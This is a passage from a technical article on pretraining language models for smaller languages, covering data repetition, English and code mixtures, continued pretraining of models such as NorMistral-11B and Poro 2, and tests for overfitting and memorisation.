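A model with a worse validation loss can even answer more questions correctly. An Arabic-only model with 1.43 billion parameters and 1 billion unique tokens had a loss of 2.514 and answered 38.4% of the questions correctly. A mixed model of the same size, with the same settings but a fifth of the Arabic text, had a loss of 2.692 and answered 40.0% correctly. Validation loss is therefore a poor guide to whether to add English, but it remains useful within a single run, where the checkpoint with the lowest Arabic loss was nearly always close to the most accurate one.

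The 13.4 multiplier is the least certain. It implies 2.7 billion Arabic tokens, more than the largest corpus in the experiment, and it compares a tuned mixed model with Arabic-only models that used transferred settings. With the same settings for both, the multiplier is 8.1. The fitted curve is also shallow, so one percentage point of accuracy changes the multiplier by about 45%. When Jeha and colleagues chose checkpoints by loss instead of accuracy, the multiplier rose from 13.4 to 47.4. The accuracies range from 34% to 41% on a test where guessing scores 25%.

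ARC Easy's questions come from English, a weakness it shares with FIN-bench. A test on Arabic literature or local law would probably show a smaller gain. For a developer who mainly wants fluent text, the multiplier of about 3 is the safer figure.

Even that gain took a lot of English text. At the largest size, about 60 billion English tokens lowered the loss as much as 440 million fresh Arabic tokens, a ratio of roughly 135 to 1. Enlarging the Arabic corpus from 200 to 500 million tokens lowered the loss almost as much, from 3.089 to 2.709. Collecting more text in the target language is therefore still worth a lot of effort, even for a developer with unlimited English text.

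### A scaling law for mixtures

Sedova and colleagues used more than 2,000 runs, with models of 101 to 805 million parameters, to study how large a share of the mix the target language should have. They mixed English web text with 50 million to 1 billion tokens of German, and with smaller ranges of French and Swahili. They also tested mathematical web pages, scientific papers, Wikipedia and the quality-filtered sets of English text.

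Overfitting depended on the number of passes over the scarce text, regardless of the mixing share, corpus size and training budget that led to that number. A share of German that was safe with a corpus of 500 million German tokens could be harmful with 50 million. The best number of passes grew during training and reached 15 to 20, well above the usual rule of four.

The best share varied much more than the best number of passes. With 50 million German tokens, the best share of German was 9.5% for the 101-million-parameter model and 1.9% for the 539-million-parameter model. Each model trained on about 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger one trained on more than five times as many tokens. By the formula for r, the best shares come to about 19 and 20 passes. At a 9.5% share, the larger model would have made about 100 passes.

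Their scaling law starts from the effective-data formula and applies it only to the target language:

D_T = U × [1 + k × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/k))]

It then adds the fresh text from the other source:

D_eff = (1 − h) × D + τ × D_T

Here τ is the value of a fresh target-language token, measured in tokens of the other source. The loss on the target language is:

L = E + A/D_eff^a + γ × h

The constants E, A, a, k, τ and γ come from fitting the law to the runs. The last term is an adjustment proportional to the target language's share.

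The law explains why mixed training tolerates so many passes. Suppose a developer replaces one English token with one more target-language token. The model loses 1 from D_eff and gains τ × e^(−(r−1)/k), because the new token repeats text the model has already processed r times. D_eff is largest when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

r = 1 + k × ln τ

For example, k = 15 and τ = 3 would give about 17 passes. The result contains neither D nor U, so a larger budget calls for a smaller share, not more passes. The γ term shifts this point as the budget changes, so the measured optimum is not constant.

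To test the law, Sedova and colleagues fitted it to the first half of each training run and used it to choose shares for the second half. They calculated how many training tokens each choice wasted compared with a run that used the best share. The median waste was 26%. A version of the law that ignored repetition wasted 88%.

The law was much less reliable when fitted to small models and applied to a larger one. The median waste was 58% for German and at least 94% for French and Swahili, where the predicted shares fell outside the tested range. The models in that study also had very little weight decay and no dropout, so 15 to 20 passes is not a general limit. The largest Arabic-English model, which had a bigger training budget and more weight decay, did best with 50 to 77 passes.

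Two other results are useful for planning:

- A developer may have two scarce sources, such as two written forms of one language. Sedova and colleagues found that setting the number of passes for each source separately, using the law for a single source, worked better than the best mixture in which the shares followed the sizes of the sources.
- When they gave the models 60 billion German tokens, enough to avoid any repetition, more German always gave a lower German loss. English makes up for missing German text but is no better than German text where there is enough of it.

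### Computer code as filler

Code is another source of fresh tokens, and there is plenty of it whatever the target language. Muennighoff and colleagues tested it on models with 4.2 billion parameters, each trained on 84 billion tokens. They replaced part of the English text with Python code at ten different rates and measured the average score on 19 language tasks. They did not compare losses because the models had trained on different kinds of text.

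Replacing up to half of the English text, or 42 billion tokens, with code did not lower the average score, but beyond half the score fell quickly. Scores on two tasks, writing text from structured data and keeping track of facts through a short story, improved as soon as the mixture contained any code. Muennighoff and colleagues suggested that code teaches a model to keep track of things over long passages.

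*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* recommends doubling a corpus with code and then making four passes over it. It predicts that the resulting eightfold increase in training tokens will be as good as eight times as much unique text. That estimate multiplies two separate results, and the experiment did not test the combination. The results also suggest a limit on how much text code can replace. With only 21 billion tokens of English, a quarter of the training budget, making four passes over the text matched fresh text, but filling the rest of the budget with code did not.

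For a smaller language, code is best as a supplement. It can teach a model to follow structure and instructions, but it contains almost no words of Finnish or Basque, and the 19 tasks tested only English. Chai and Xiong found that code also overfits sooner than prose when it repeats, so developers who use it should have enough to avoid many passes. Poro made 1.5 passes over its code, well within that limit.

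### Do the languages compete for space?

The main objection to mixing is that every language takes up part of the model's limited capacity. Adding languages can raise the loss on the languages already in the mix, an effect researchers call the curse of multilinguality.

*ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of mixing languages in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters and text from more than 400 languages. The number of languages affected a given language's loss most, and the harm from adding languages shrank as models grew. The objection to mixing is therefore strongest for a small model that covers many languages and weaker for a large one that covers two or three.

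They also estimated how much training on one language helps with another. For each pair, they trained a model of 2 billion parameters on equal parts of both languages and counted the tokens it needed to match a model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language alone. A score of zero means it needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, so the other language neither helped nor hindered. A positive score means the other language helped.

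English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian, or Indonesian and Malay, also helped each other. Pairs with the same script averaged −0.23 and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, so the typical partner hurt slightly, and hurt less when the script was the same. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

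These negative averages are compatible with the gains in the Arabic experiment because the pair scores come from a fixed half-and-half mixture and do not measure what happens when the target-language text runs out. Jeha and colleagues tested that case and chose the best mixing share for each model. Arabic and English use different scripts, so a language written in the Latin alphabet might gain more from English than Arabic did. Finnish uses the Latin alphabet but has no large close relative, so English was the obvious partner for Poro.

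Using a mixture-of-experts model can also reduce the competition. Such a model stores many alternative versions of some of its layers, called experts, and uses only one or a few for each token, so it can hold far more parameters with little extra computation per token. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained models with 64 combinations of model size, number of experts and number of languages. When they expanded the training text from 12 languages to 200 and kept the number of tokens per language the same, the loss on the original 12 rose 83% less in a model with 32 experts than in an ordinary model.

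The result comes from models that use 93 to 590 million parameters for each token, and it covers 200 languages instead of two. The average loss can also hide worse results in individual languages. In one typical case, Dag and colleagues restored the average after an expansion, but many of the original languages were still worse off. A developer of a model for one language should therefore track the loss on that language rather than the average.

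Using a mixture-of-experts model does not remove the problem of repetition. Dag and colleagues tested their scaling law on a larger model with 21 billion stored parameters, trained on 200 languages. The law was least accurate for languages whose text had been repeated many times. When they added a discount for repeated text, the typical error fell by 45% but was still several times larger than on the smaller models.

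### Why small pilot runs pick the wrong share

Most developers choose a mixture by testing several in short runs and using the best one in the full run. This goes wrong when one source is scarce, because a shorter run repeats the same text fewer times. *Repetition Mismatch* measures the error with models of 30 million to 1.17 billion parameters trained on English web text and a small set of high-quality Wikipedia articles. The test was loss on unseen Wikipedia articles, so Wikipedia stood in for the target language.

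The full run had 3.74 billion tokens and the Wikipedia set had 117 million. A pilot with a sixteenth of the budget has 232 million tokens. The researchers corrected the mismatch by also cutting the Wikipedia set to a sixteenth. This works because the reduction cancels out of the formula for r:

h × (D/16) / (U/16) = h × D / U

The table shows the effect for the largest model.

| | Full run | Pilot, whole Wikipedia set | Pilot, a sixteenth of the set |
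|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 3.74 billion | 232 million | 232 million |
| Unique Wikipedia tokens | 117 million | 117 million | 7.3 million |
| Passes at a 15% share | 4.8 | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Passes at a 100% share | 32 | 2 | 32 |
| Best Wikipedia share | 15% | 100% | within 10 points of 15% |

In the uncorrected pilot, even a run on nothing but Wikipedia makes only two passes over the text. A larger share of Wikipedia therefore always looks better, and the best mix appears to contain no web text. In the full run, training on Wikipedia alone would take 32 passes. A developer of a Finnish model could make the same mistake by choosing 100% Finnish based on a pilot in which the Finnish text has not yet started to repeat.

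The correction worked with a single pilot length for all four models from 124 million parameters up, and on a second scarce source of medical abstracts. It failed for the 30-million-parameter model, probably because a sixteenth of the corpus left it too little unique text to learn from. That model did best with about 24 passes in the full run. Uncorrected pilots can also work if researchers test several lengths and extrapolate the trend. At 1.17 billion parameters, uncorrected pilots at three or four lengths did better than corrected ones, but they used 44% to 94% as many tokens as the full run for each mixture tested.

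Even the corrected method takes more than a sixteenth of the full run's computation, because the developer has to test several shares. Testing eight takes about half. The pilots in this study kept the model at full size. Shrinking the model as well, in proportion to the corpus, would greatly reduce the computation, and Chai and Xiong's results on single-source training suggest that the best number of passes would hardly change. The study did not test this on mixtures, and it used only English text.

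With two scarce sources, a single pilot length was not enough to find the best mixture. For the 757-million-parameter model, it gave 85% web text, but the best share was 65%. Adding a second pilot, twice as long, gave the right mixture.

A mixture chosen in pilots can also leave target-language text unused. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-English models, reports 56 pilot studies at 2.7 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter. One part Arabic to two parts English gave a good balance, but at that ratio the full run would not have used all of the Arabic text. The paper therefore tests ratios of 1 to 1.5 and 1 to 1 on a model with 6.7 billion parameters. By the formula for r, using all of the target-language text at least once requires a share of at least U/D.

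## Starting from a model trained on other languages

Training a model from scratch on a mixture of languages uses compute to teach it English as well as the target language. Only 13% of the trillion tokens in Poro 34B's training run were Finnish. Continued pretraining avoids most of the computation spent on English by starting from a model that has already learned it.

The main danger is catastrophic forgetting. Further training changes the parameters that hold the model's existing abilities, so those abilities decay if the new text does not exercise them. Developers counter this with replay, which means mixing the kinds of text the model first learned from into the new text.

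### BLUUMI, the early Finnish case

In 2023, Luukkonen and colleagues tried this alongside their seven Finnish-only models. They started from BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters trained on 46 languages, officially not including Finnish. They continued its training on a mixture of its original training text and Finnish text, and called the result BLUUMI.

BLUUMI scored 12 to 18 percentage points higher than BLOOM on FIN-bench, depending on how many solved examples the prompt contained. The researchers found no significant difference between the two on English tasks. BLUUMI also scored about 10 points higher than the best Finnish-only model. However, it has 13 times as many parameters as the largest Finnish-only model, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of starting from a trained model.

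### The three stages of NorMistral-11B

The Norwegian model that Samuel and colleagues built started from Mistral-Nemo-12B, and its training had three stages.

1. **New tokenizer.** Because the new tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word, the finished model runs more than 30% faster on Norwegian. Its smaller vocabulary also removes about 800 million parameters from the input and output embedding tables, so the 12-billion-parameter model shrank to 11.4 billion.
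2. **Embedding alignment.** The old embedding tables do not fit the new vocabulary. Where a token exists in both vocabularies, the researchers copied its old vector. For every other token, they split it with the old tokenizer and averaged the vectors of the pieces. They then trained only the two tables for 1,000 steps, with the rest of the network frozen. Without this stage, the loss jumps at the start of training, and the large, almost random adjustments that follow damage what the network already knows.
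3. **Full training.** The researchers unfroze the whole network and trained it on 250 billion tokens, or 22 per parameter. This took 8.5 days on 256 graphics processors and about 1.7 × 10^22 operations, roughly 30% fewer than the Finnish 13B trained from scratch.

The team reached 250 billion tokens by adding Danish, Swedish, Icelandic, Faroese, English and computer code, and by repeating the text in the target languages. It relied on the four-pass rule in general but capped the scarcest text at 16 passes. The 40 million words of Northern Sámi text is about 73 million tokens, so 16 passes gives 1.2 billion tokens, or 0.5% of the training run.

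### What the Norwegian model gained and lost

The table compares the finished model with Mistral-Nemo-12B. Scales differ between tests, but higher is always better.

| Test | Mistral-Nemo-12B | NorMistral-11B |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcaster's quiz, Bokmål | 47.4 | 63.7 |
| Broadcaster's quiz, Nynorsk | 47.2 | 71.9 |
| Common sense, Bokmål | 46.9 | 61.0 |
| Grammar correction, Bokmål | 43.9 | 52.6 |
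| Translation from English to Northern Sámi | 6.5 | 50.4 |
| Finding answers in a passage (NorQuAD) | 76.5 | 76.7 |
| Summarising, Bokmål | 44.9 | 45.0 |
| Reading comprehension (Belebele), Bokmål | 62.8 | 56.7 |
| Science questions (NorOpenBookQA), Bokmål | 86.9 | 77.9 |

The gains are largest on tests of Norwegian knowledge and of the languages themselves. The losses are on Belebele, a well-known multilingual test, and on questions adapted from a popular English benchmark. The model may have forgotten some general knowledge or reasoning, or, as Samuel and colleagues suggest, Mistral-Nemo's training text may have contained some of the test questions, making its original scores too high. The test suite has no English tasks, so the results can't be used to measure how much English the model lost.

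The researchers also tested checkpoints from different points in the training run.

| Test | Original model | After embedding alignment | 10,000 steps | 30,000 steps | 50,000 steps | 60,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorQuAD | 76.5 | 73.5 | 69.3 | 66.2 | 70.4 | 76.7 |
| Sentiment | 86.9 | 89.4 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 90.5 |
| Quiz, Bokmål | 47.4 | 44.2 | 55.4 | 59.0 | 60.2 | 63.7 |
| Translation to Bokmål | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 58.7 | 58.8 |

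Replacing the tokenizer lowered scores by about 3 points on two tests and raised them by about 2 on the others. Nearly all the improvement in translation came in the first 10,000 steps, or 42 billion tokens, while the quiz score rose until the end. The NorQuAD score first fell by 10 points and did not fully recover until the last part of training.

Samuel and colleagues take the continued improvement as evidence that repeating the Norwegian text at least four times was worthwhile. But the learning rate fell during the last 10,000 steps, which usually improves a model whether or not its text repeats. The checkpoints therefore do not show how much the later passes helped.

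### Continued training against training from scratch

Samuel and colleagues also trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same Norwegian corpus with the same architecture and tokenizer, one starting from random parameters and the other from a Mistral model. The model that started from Mistral scored 64.8 on NorQuAD and 57.9 on the quiz, compared with 43.7 and 48.2 for the model that started from random parameters. It also led by about 4 points in sentiment and translation.

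*NorwAI's Large Language Models* (2026), a report on another family of Norwegian models, covers the same pair in a broader set of tests.

| 7-billion-parameter model | Overall | Norwegian language | Norwegian and world knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, not adapted | 39.7 | 23.4 | 43.5 |
| NorMistral-7B, from scratch | 38.5 | 53.2 | 25.4 |
| NorMistral-7B, continued | 43.6 | 59.2 | 38.7 |
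| NorwAI-Mistral-7B, continued | 45.5 | 47.2 | 39.5 |

The model trained from scratch learned Norwegian but few facts, and its overall score was slightly below that of the unadapted English-centred model. Continued training taught the language better and kept most of the knowledge.

Training from scratch can win if the run is long enough. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches for eight languages with 2-billion-parameter models. The models that continued from a multilingual checkpoint were ahead at first, but those trained from scratch overtook them after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. The researchers also fitted a formula for the number of operations at which this happens:

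operations = 1.11 × 10^6 × N^1.65

Their paper also gives a constant nine times larger, but only the smaller one matches the measured crossovers. Dividing the number of operations by 6 × N, where N is the number of parameters, gives 206 billion tokens for a 2-billion-parameter model and about 640 billion for a model the size of NorMistral-11B, though the second figure is an extrapolation.

The formula doesn't account for repeated text. The corpus that Samuel and colleagues used has about 29 billion Norwegian tokens, so a Norwegian-only run of 640 billion tokens would need 22 passes. The later passes would help much less than fresh text, so the crossover would come even later, if it came at all. For most smaller languages, continued pretraining is therefore the better choice whenever a suitable model exists.

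### Choosing the starting model and its tokenizer

A model that is strong in English may be a better starting point than one that already handles the target language. *Continued Pretraining* (Zosa, Luoma and colleagues, 2025) describes Poro 2, a pair of Finnish models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, built from Meta's Llama 3.1. In early tests for the project, a model's ability in English predicted its eventual ability in Finnish better than anything else.

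Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026), in *EstLLM*, found something similar for Estonian. They further trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Apertus. About 40% of Apertus's original training text was non-English. Before the further training, Apertus scored 63.6% on eight Estonian tests and Llama scored 54.0%. Afterwards, Llama scored 69.5% and Apertus 68.0%.

Whether to replace the tokenizer depends on the length of the run. Zosa and colleagues kept Llama's, although it splits Finnish words into more pieces than a Finnish tokenizer would. *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer* (2026) reports a direct test using a gigabyte each of Nepali and English text. With two starting models, the original tokenizer gave the lowest loss on unseen Nepali. In one comparison, the loss was 0.471 bits per byte with the original tokenizer, 0.483 with Nepali tokens added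 in the standard way, and 0.509 with the paper's own method of adding them.

A gigabyte is a few hundred million tokens, probably too little for a model to learn good vectors for thousands of new tokens. NorMistral-11B had 250 billion training tokens to learn them from. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) describes a way to replace the vocabulary without alignment training. Its developers calculated vectors for a 49,000-token Portuguese vocabulary from those of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, then trained on 50 to 100 billion Portuguese tokens. Their 3.7-billion-parameter model scored 59.21 on a set of Portuguese tests, slightly above the 57.86 of the Qwen3 model it came from. Where alignment training is necessary, it may take more than 1,000 steps. The translation project behind *Omnilingual MT* (2026) used 10,000.

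### Protecting what the model already knows

BLUUMI's developers had BLOOM's original training text. Most developers don't have the training text of the model they start from, so they have to guess what kinds of text to replay.

Zosa and colleagues began with 50 billion tokens, of which 70% were Finnish, 25% English, 4% code and 1% translation pairs. The 8-billion-parameter model's Finnish scores rose by about 6 points on average, but its English scores fell by about 10, with the largest drop in mathematics. Replacing the code with the same amount of mathematical text preserved much more of the model's mathematical ability in English. It also improved the model's mathematics in Finnish, although the added text was in English.

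For the final run, they used 165 billion tokens, with 30% each of Finnish, English and code, and 10% mathematics.

| Average score | Llama 3.1 8B | Poro 2 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Poro 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish tests | 39.2 | 50.0 | 60.3 | 64.2 |
| English tests without mathematics | 64.3 | 63.2 | 71.4 | 71.9 |
| School mathematics in English | 78.0 | 54.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| Programming, first attempt | 36.0 | 31.1 | 57.3 | 48.8 |

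The 8-billion-parameter model lost 23 points in English mathematics even with this mixture. The larger model lost nothing in mathematics or general English, so size protects against forgetting. But both models became worse at programming despite the large share of code.

Further training can remove abilities that ordinary benchmarks don't test. Llama 3.1 8B can handle inputs of 128,000 tokens. AMD's *Enabling Language-specific Reasoning in Multilingual Models with Reinforcement Learning* explains that Poro 2 8B, which was built from it, lost this ability because its developers trained it on sequences of about 8,000 tokens.

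Replay may also help the target language. Dorkin and colleagues compared a Llama model trained only on Estonian with a mixed model whose main training text was about a quarter Estonian. The mixed model scored 69.5% on the Estonian tests, and the Estonian-only model scored 64.1%. The average English score, 76.9% before training, fell to 75.4% for the mixed model and 67.0% for the Estonian-only model. But the mixed model also processed several times as many tokens, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the mixture and how much from the longer run. Estonian speakers who compared the two models' answers had no significant overall preference.

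The same team recovered some lost abilities without further training. They subtracted the parameters of Meta's pretrained Llama 3.1 from those of its instruction-tuned version, then added half of the difference to their instruction-tuned Estonian model, leaving out the embeddings. This raised the Estonian model's score on a test of following precise instructions from 75.3% to 81.7% in English and from 51.7% to 61.4% in Estonian. The method takes almost no computation, but it requires both versions of the starting model.

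### How many passes are safe

Most projects that adapt a model to a new language have repeated their training text because Muennighoff and colleagues found that repetition works when training a model from scratch. Dorkin and colleagues point out that few of these projects tested whether it helped. In their own test, on 8.6 billion Estonian tokens, they found little benefit after the first pass.

| Passes over the Estonian text | Estonian tests | English tests | Translation into Estonian (BLEU) |
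|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0 | 76.9 | 13.5 |
| 1 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 28.1 |
| 2 | 70.2 | 75.5 | 27.0 |
| 3 | 70.4 | 74.4 | 28.2 |

Speakers who compared the models after one and two passes found that the second pass did not improve fluency, grammar or any other quality. Zosa and colleagues repeated 44 billion Finnish tokens two and three times and found no reliable gain in Finnish, while English scores declined steadily. Both teams used one pass for their final models.

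Results differ for much smaller corpora. *Entropy-Guided Token Dropout* (2025) reports continued pretraining on 100 million tokens of mathematical text mixed with a much larger amount of general text. Thirty passes over the mathematical text clearly beat one, but too many passes reduced performance. In *Expanding the Lexicon of Ge'ez Based African Languages* (2026), a model trained for 60 passes over a small Amharic and Tigrinya corpus had its lowest validation loss at pass 56. That model, like BERT, learns by filling in hidden words, so it should tolerate more repetition than a text-generating model. In *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026), models pretrained on English web text tolerated 64 repetitions of specialised text before they overfitted, but these were brief, small-scale runs.

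The total amount of target-language text a model processes, counting repeats, could explain these results. One pass over the Estonian corpus is 8.6 billion tokens, while thirty passes over 100 million tokens are 3 billion. NorMistral-11B processed 1.2 billion tokens of Northern Sámi in up to 16 passes and translated into Northern Sámi far better than any other model in the comparison. However, Samuel and colleagues did not train a version with fewer passes.

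Replay should also make repetition safer, because most of the training text stays fresh. Sedova and colleagues found this in models trained from scratch on mixtures, and the larger models did best with fewer passes. But a pretrained model gains less from later passes, because its existing knowledge means it doesn't need them to learn facts or reasoning.

For a corpus of billions of tokens, the useful number of passes therefore seems lower than the four often recommended for training from scratch. For a corpus of around 100 million tokens inside a large mixture, it can be much higher. This is an inference from separate projects, because no study has compared training from scratch with continued training on the same small language while varying the number of passes in both. The two direct tests also measured benchmark scores rather than validation loss, which might have shown a clearer benefit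 or harm.

Repetition that is easy to miss can still ruin a training run. *SMOL* (2025) adapted a model to translate between English and 115 languages, using the same English sentences for every language. When translating into English, the model had to predict each English sentence about 115 times in one pass over the data. It overfitted badly and got worse on every language pair. Developers who use parallel translations need to count how often text repeats in each language separately.

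When a language has very little text, rewriting and translation are an alternative to training on it dozens of times. *BYOL* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to clean up native text in Chichewa and Māori, then mixed it in equal parts with cleaned-up English and translations of that English. It used a strong model for the native text because errors there would carry over into later training.

### Dedicated models against the strongest general ones

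Dorkin and colleagues ran a public website where Estonian speakers asked their own questions and chose between two anonymous answers. About 15,000 votes produced a ranking in which a higher score means people preferred the model more often. The published part of the ranking lists only open models.

| Model | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 685 billion | 1457 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1442 |
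| Llama 4 Maverick | 402 billion | 1432 |
| Gemma 3 | 27 billion | 1413 |
| Estonian model based on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 1384 |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 1358 |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 1328 |

The Estonian model officially shares first place, but only because it had just 110 votes, which gave it a wide margin of error. An earlier version, without the added instruction-tuning difference, had 541 votes and a score of 1376, just below the top group. Even so, an 8-billion-parameter model came close to general models 50 to 125 times its size. In Finnish, Poro 2 8B tied with Llama 3.3 70B in a conversation test judged by GPT-4o, and Poro 2 70B clearly beat the Llama model.

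These general models date from 2024 and 2025, and none is among the strongest available. On the Sahara leaderboard for African languages, from the Canadian research group UBC NLP, the proprietary models Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 average 55.7 and 50.0, while the best open model, Command A, averages 29.9. The top 12 entries are all general models. A developer who adapts an open model to one of these languages therefore starts far behind the proprietary ones, and newer proprietary models have probably widened the gap. Size alone does not close the gap. *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, reports that the EuroLLM family still trails the best open-weight models overall.

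Developers build their own models for reasons other than benchmark scores. AMD's *Extending Context and Exploring Multilingual Reasoning with Poro 2 Long* lists Europe's digital sovereignty, competitiveness and wider access to multilingual AI. Samuel and colleagues emphasise openness, and they released their model under a permissive licence and trained it on corpora that anyone can inspect. A tokenizer built for the language also makes a model faster to run, and small models cost less.

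Continued pretraining somewhat weakens the argument that building a model gives a developer independence. NorMistral-11B, which was built from Mistral-Nemo, is only partly transparent because Mistral has not disclosed Mistral-Nemo's training text. Zosa and colleagues note that the Llama and Gemma licences also limit what developers may do with the models or their output. A developer who needs full control over the training text has to start from a model with open data, such as BLOOM, or train from scratch.

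## Checking the model for overfitting

Developers need to measure the effects of repetition whether they train a model from random parameters or start from someone else's model. Several of the measurements need text that the model has never read, so developers have to set that text aside before training.

### Holding out text

Holding out whole documents for validation before the software packs the text into sequences keeps parts of one article from ending up in both the training and validation sets. A long article fills several sequences, so the easiest method, setting aside a random share of the packed sequences, may put its first half in the training set and its second half in the validation set.

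A second validation set should come entirely from sources left out of training, such as one regional newspaper and one discussion forum. A small corpus often comes largely from a few big websites, and a model can keep improving on pages from those sites while it gets worse at other text.

Ordinary duplicate removal misses many edited copies, and if a copy of a held-out page stays in the training set, the model has another chance to memorise it on every pass. Because the held-out set is small, the developer can compare each of its documents with the whole corpus and delete even loose matches from the training set. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, where they trained English models on text with book passages, biographies and test questions inserted a known number of times. They removed every training document that already matched an inserted text, 7,540 in all, or less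 than 0.002% of the corpus.

A million tokens is a reasonable size for each set. If the loss on single tokens has a standard deviation of about 2.5, the average over a million tokens has a standard error of about 0.0025, or somewhat more because tokens in the same document are related. A set of this size uses 0.03% of the Basque text in HPLT 3.0, but 1.4% of the Northern Sámi text.

### Reading the loss curves

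After every pass, the developer measures the loss on the held-out text and on a fixed sample of training documents. The sample should come from all parts of the pass, because a model predicts text better soon after training on it. In *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained a 100-million-parameter model on 500 billion English tokens without repeats and tested checkpoints on earlier training text. The advantage over unseen text was largest about 150 million tokens after the model had trained on the text, and had mostly faded between 1 and 5 billion tokens. Such a model would therefore still have some of this advantage when a corpus of a few hundred million tokens repeats.

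The losses in this table are invented. They show three runs of eight passes each.

| After pass | Healthy: training | Healthy: validation | Diminishing returns: training | Diminishing returns: validation | Overfitting: training | Overfitting: validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.62 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| 2 | 2.46 | 2.50 | 2.44 | 2.51 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 3 | 2.38 | 2.43 | 2.35 | 2.47 | 2.22 | 2.46 |
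| 4 | 2.33 | 2.39 | 2.28 | 2.45 | 2.03 | 2.48 |
| 6 | 2.25 | 2.33 | 2.17 | 2.44 | 1.66 | 2.61 |
| 8 | 2.19 | 2.29 | 2.08 | 2.44 | 1.33 | 2.83 |

The gap between training and validation loss widens in all three runs, so a gap alone is not a reason to stop training. In the healthy run, validation loss is still falling by 0.02 per pass at the end, and more passes would probably help. In the second run, the last four passes use half of the run's computation and lower validation loss by 0.01. The third run overfits from the fourth pass, and its validation loss is higher after eight passes than after one.

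The developer of the third run could keep the checkpoint from pass 3, but it was saved before the final lowering of the learning rate, which usually reduces the loss. If the schedule keeps the rate constant until the last stretch of training, as the one Samuel and colleagues used does, the developer can instead return to the checkpoint from pass 2 and lower the rate during the third pass. The developer could also raise the weight decay or fill the remaining steps mostly with new text in another language.

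Separate curves for each source are also useful, because the model overfits formulaic text sooner than varied prose and an average across sources can hide this. A repetition limit found for one mixture may not suit another. Zuo and colleagues trained models on 800 million tokens of mathematical problems, with varying amounts of web text added to each pass. Accuracy on a mathematics test peaked after about 30 passes when each pass totalled 850 million tokens, and after about 175 when each totalled 1.6 billion. They attribute the difference to the longer interval between repeats, but the longer passes also contained more web text, and the experiment did not fully separate the two effects.

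In *Goldfish*, Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2024) used validation loss to limit the number of passes over the training data. They trained 1,154 small models, each on a single language, for 350 languages. The training sets ranged from 5 megabytes (equivalent to about 1 million English tokens) to 1 gigabyte (about 200 million). Every model made 10 passes, because validation loss often rose with more passes in the 5-megabyte runs. Using the same limit for every corpus made the languages easy to compare, but it may not be the best limit for the larger sets. The 1-gigabyte models had about 1.6 unique tokens per parameter, compared with about 0.03 for the 5-megabyte models.

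The Goldfish models predicted test sentences better than four much larger multilingual models in 98 of 204 languages. Chang and colleagues kept the test sentences out of the training text, then checked whether any remained. In 98% of the languages, they found fewer than 10 of about 2,000 test sentences in the training data.

### Testing for memorised text

A model can memorise training text before its validation loss starts to rise. In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) trained models of 125 million to 13 billion parameters repeatedly on 103 million tokens of Wikipedia. Just before validation loss began to rise, the larger models' top guesses for the next token in the training text were generally right more often. This measure also counts tokens that any good model would guess, so a stricter test is whether the model can reproduce long continuations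 of its training text exactly.

The basic test comes from Carlini, Lee and colleagues' *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022). They gave a model the opening of a training passage, had it choose the most probable token at each step, and counted a success if the next 50 tokens matched the original exactly. On a test set that deliberately included many passages repeated often in the training text, a tenfold increase in model size raised the success rate by 19 percentage points, and the rate also rose steadily with the number of copies of a passage. A 1.3-billion-parameter model completed about 40% of the passages. A model of similar size trained on a different corpus completed about 6%, mostly number sequences and common phrases, so most of the 40% was memorised.

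Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how the number of times a model reads a text affects how much of it the model can reproduce exactly. They trained three models on 83 billion English tokens, including groups of 500 book excerpts that each appeared a set number of times. They used the first 50 tokens of each excerpt as the prompt. The table gives the longest exact continuation for each group, with the number of excerpts that reached it in brackets.

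| Times read | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | none | none | 50 tokens (2) |
| 16 | 50 tokens (1) | 500 tokens (4) | 5,000 tokens (2) |
| 32 | 3,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (46) |
| 64 | 5,000 tokens (1) | 7,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (131) |
| 128 | 7,000 tokens (1) | 8,000 tokens (3) | 8,000 tokens (248) |

No model reproduced 50 tokens of an excerpt that had appeared in training fewer than 8 times. After 128 appearances, the largest model could reproduce nearly half of the excerpts almost to the end. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt started even slightly after the opening, so a test that uses prompts from the middle of documents can miss most of what a model has memorised. Every excerpt began at the start of a training sequence. Repacking documents on each pass changes where they begin in the sequence,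 which might weaken this recall, though the study did not test this.

Memorisation depends on how often a text is repeated relative to the length of the training run. Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts equally often into runs of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models memorised them less in the longer run. The Finnish models of 2023 were trained on their news archives about 16 times, but in runs of 300 billion tokens, so the table may overstate the risk for a Finnish model of the same size.

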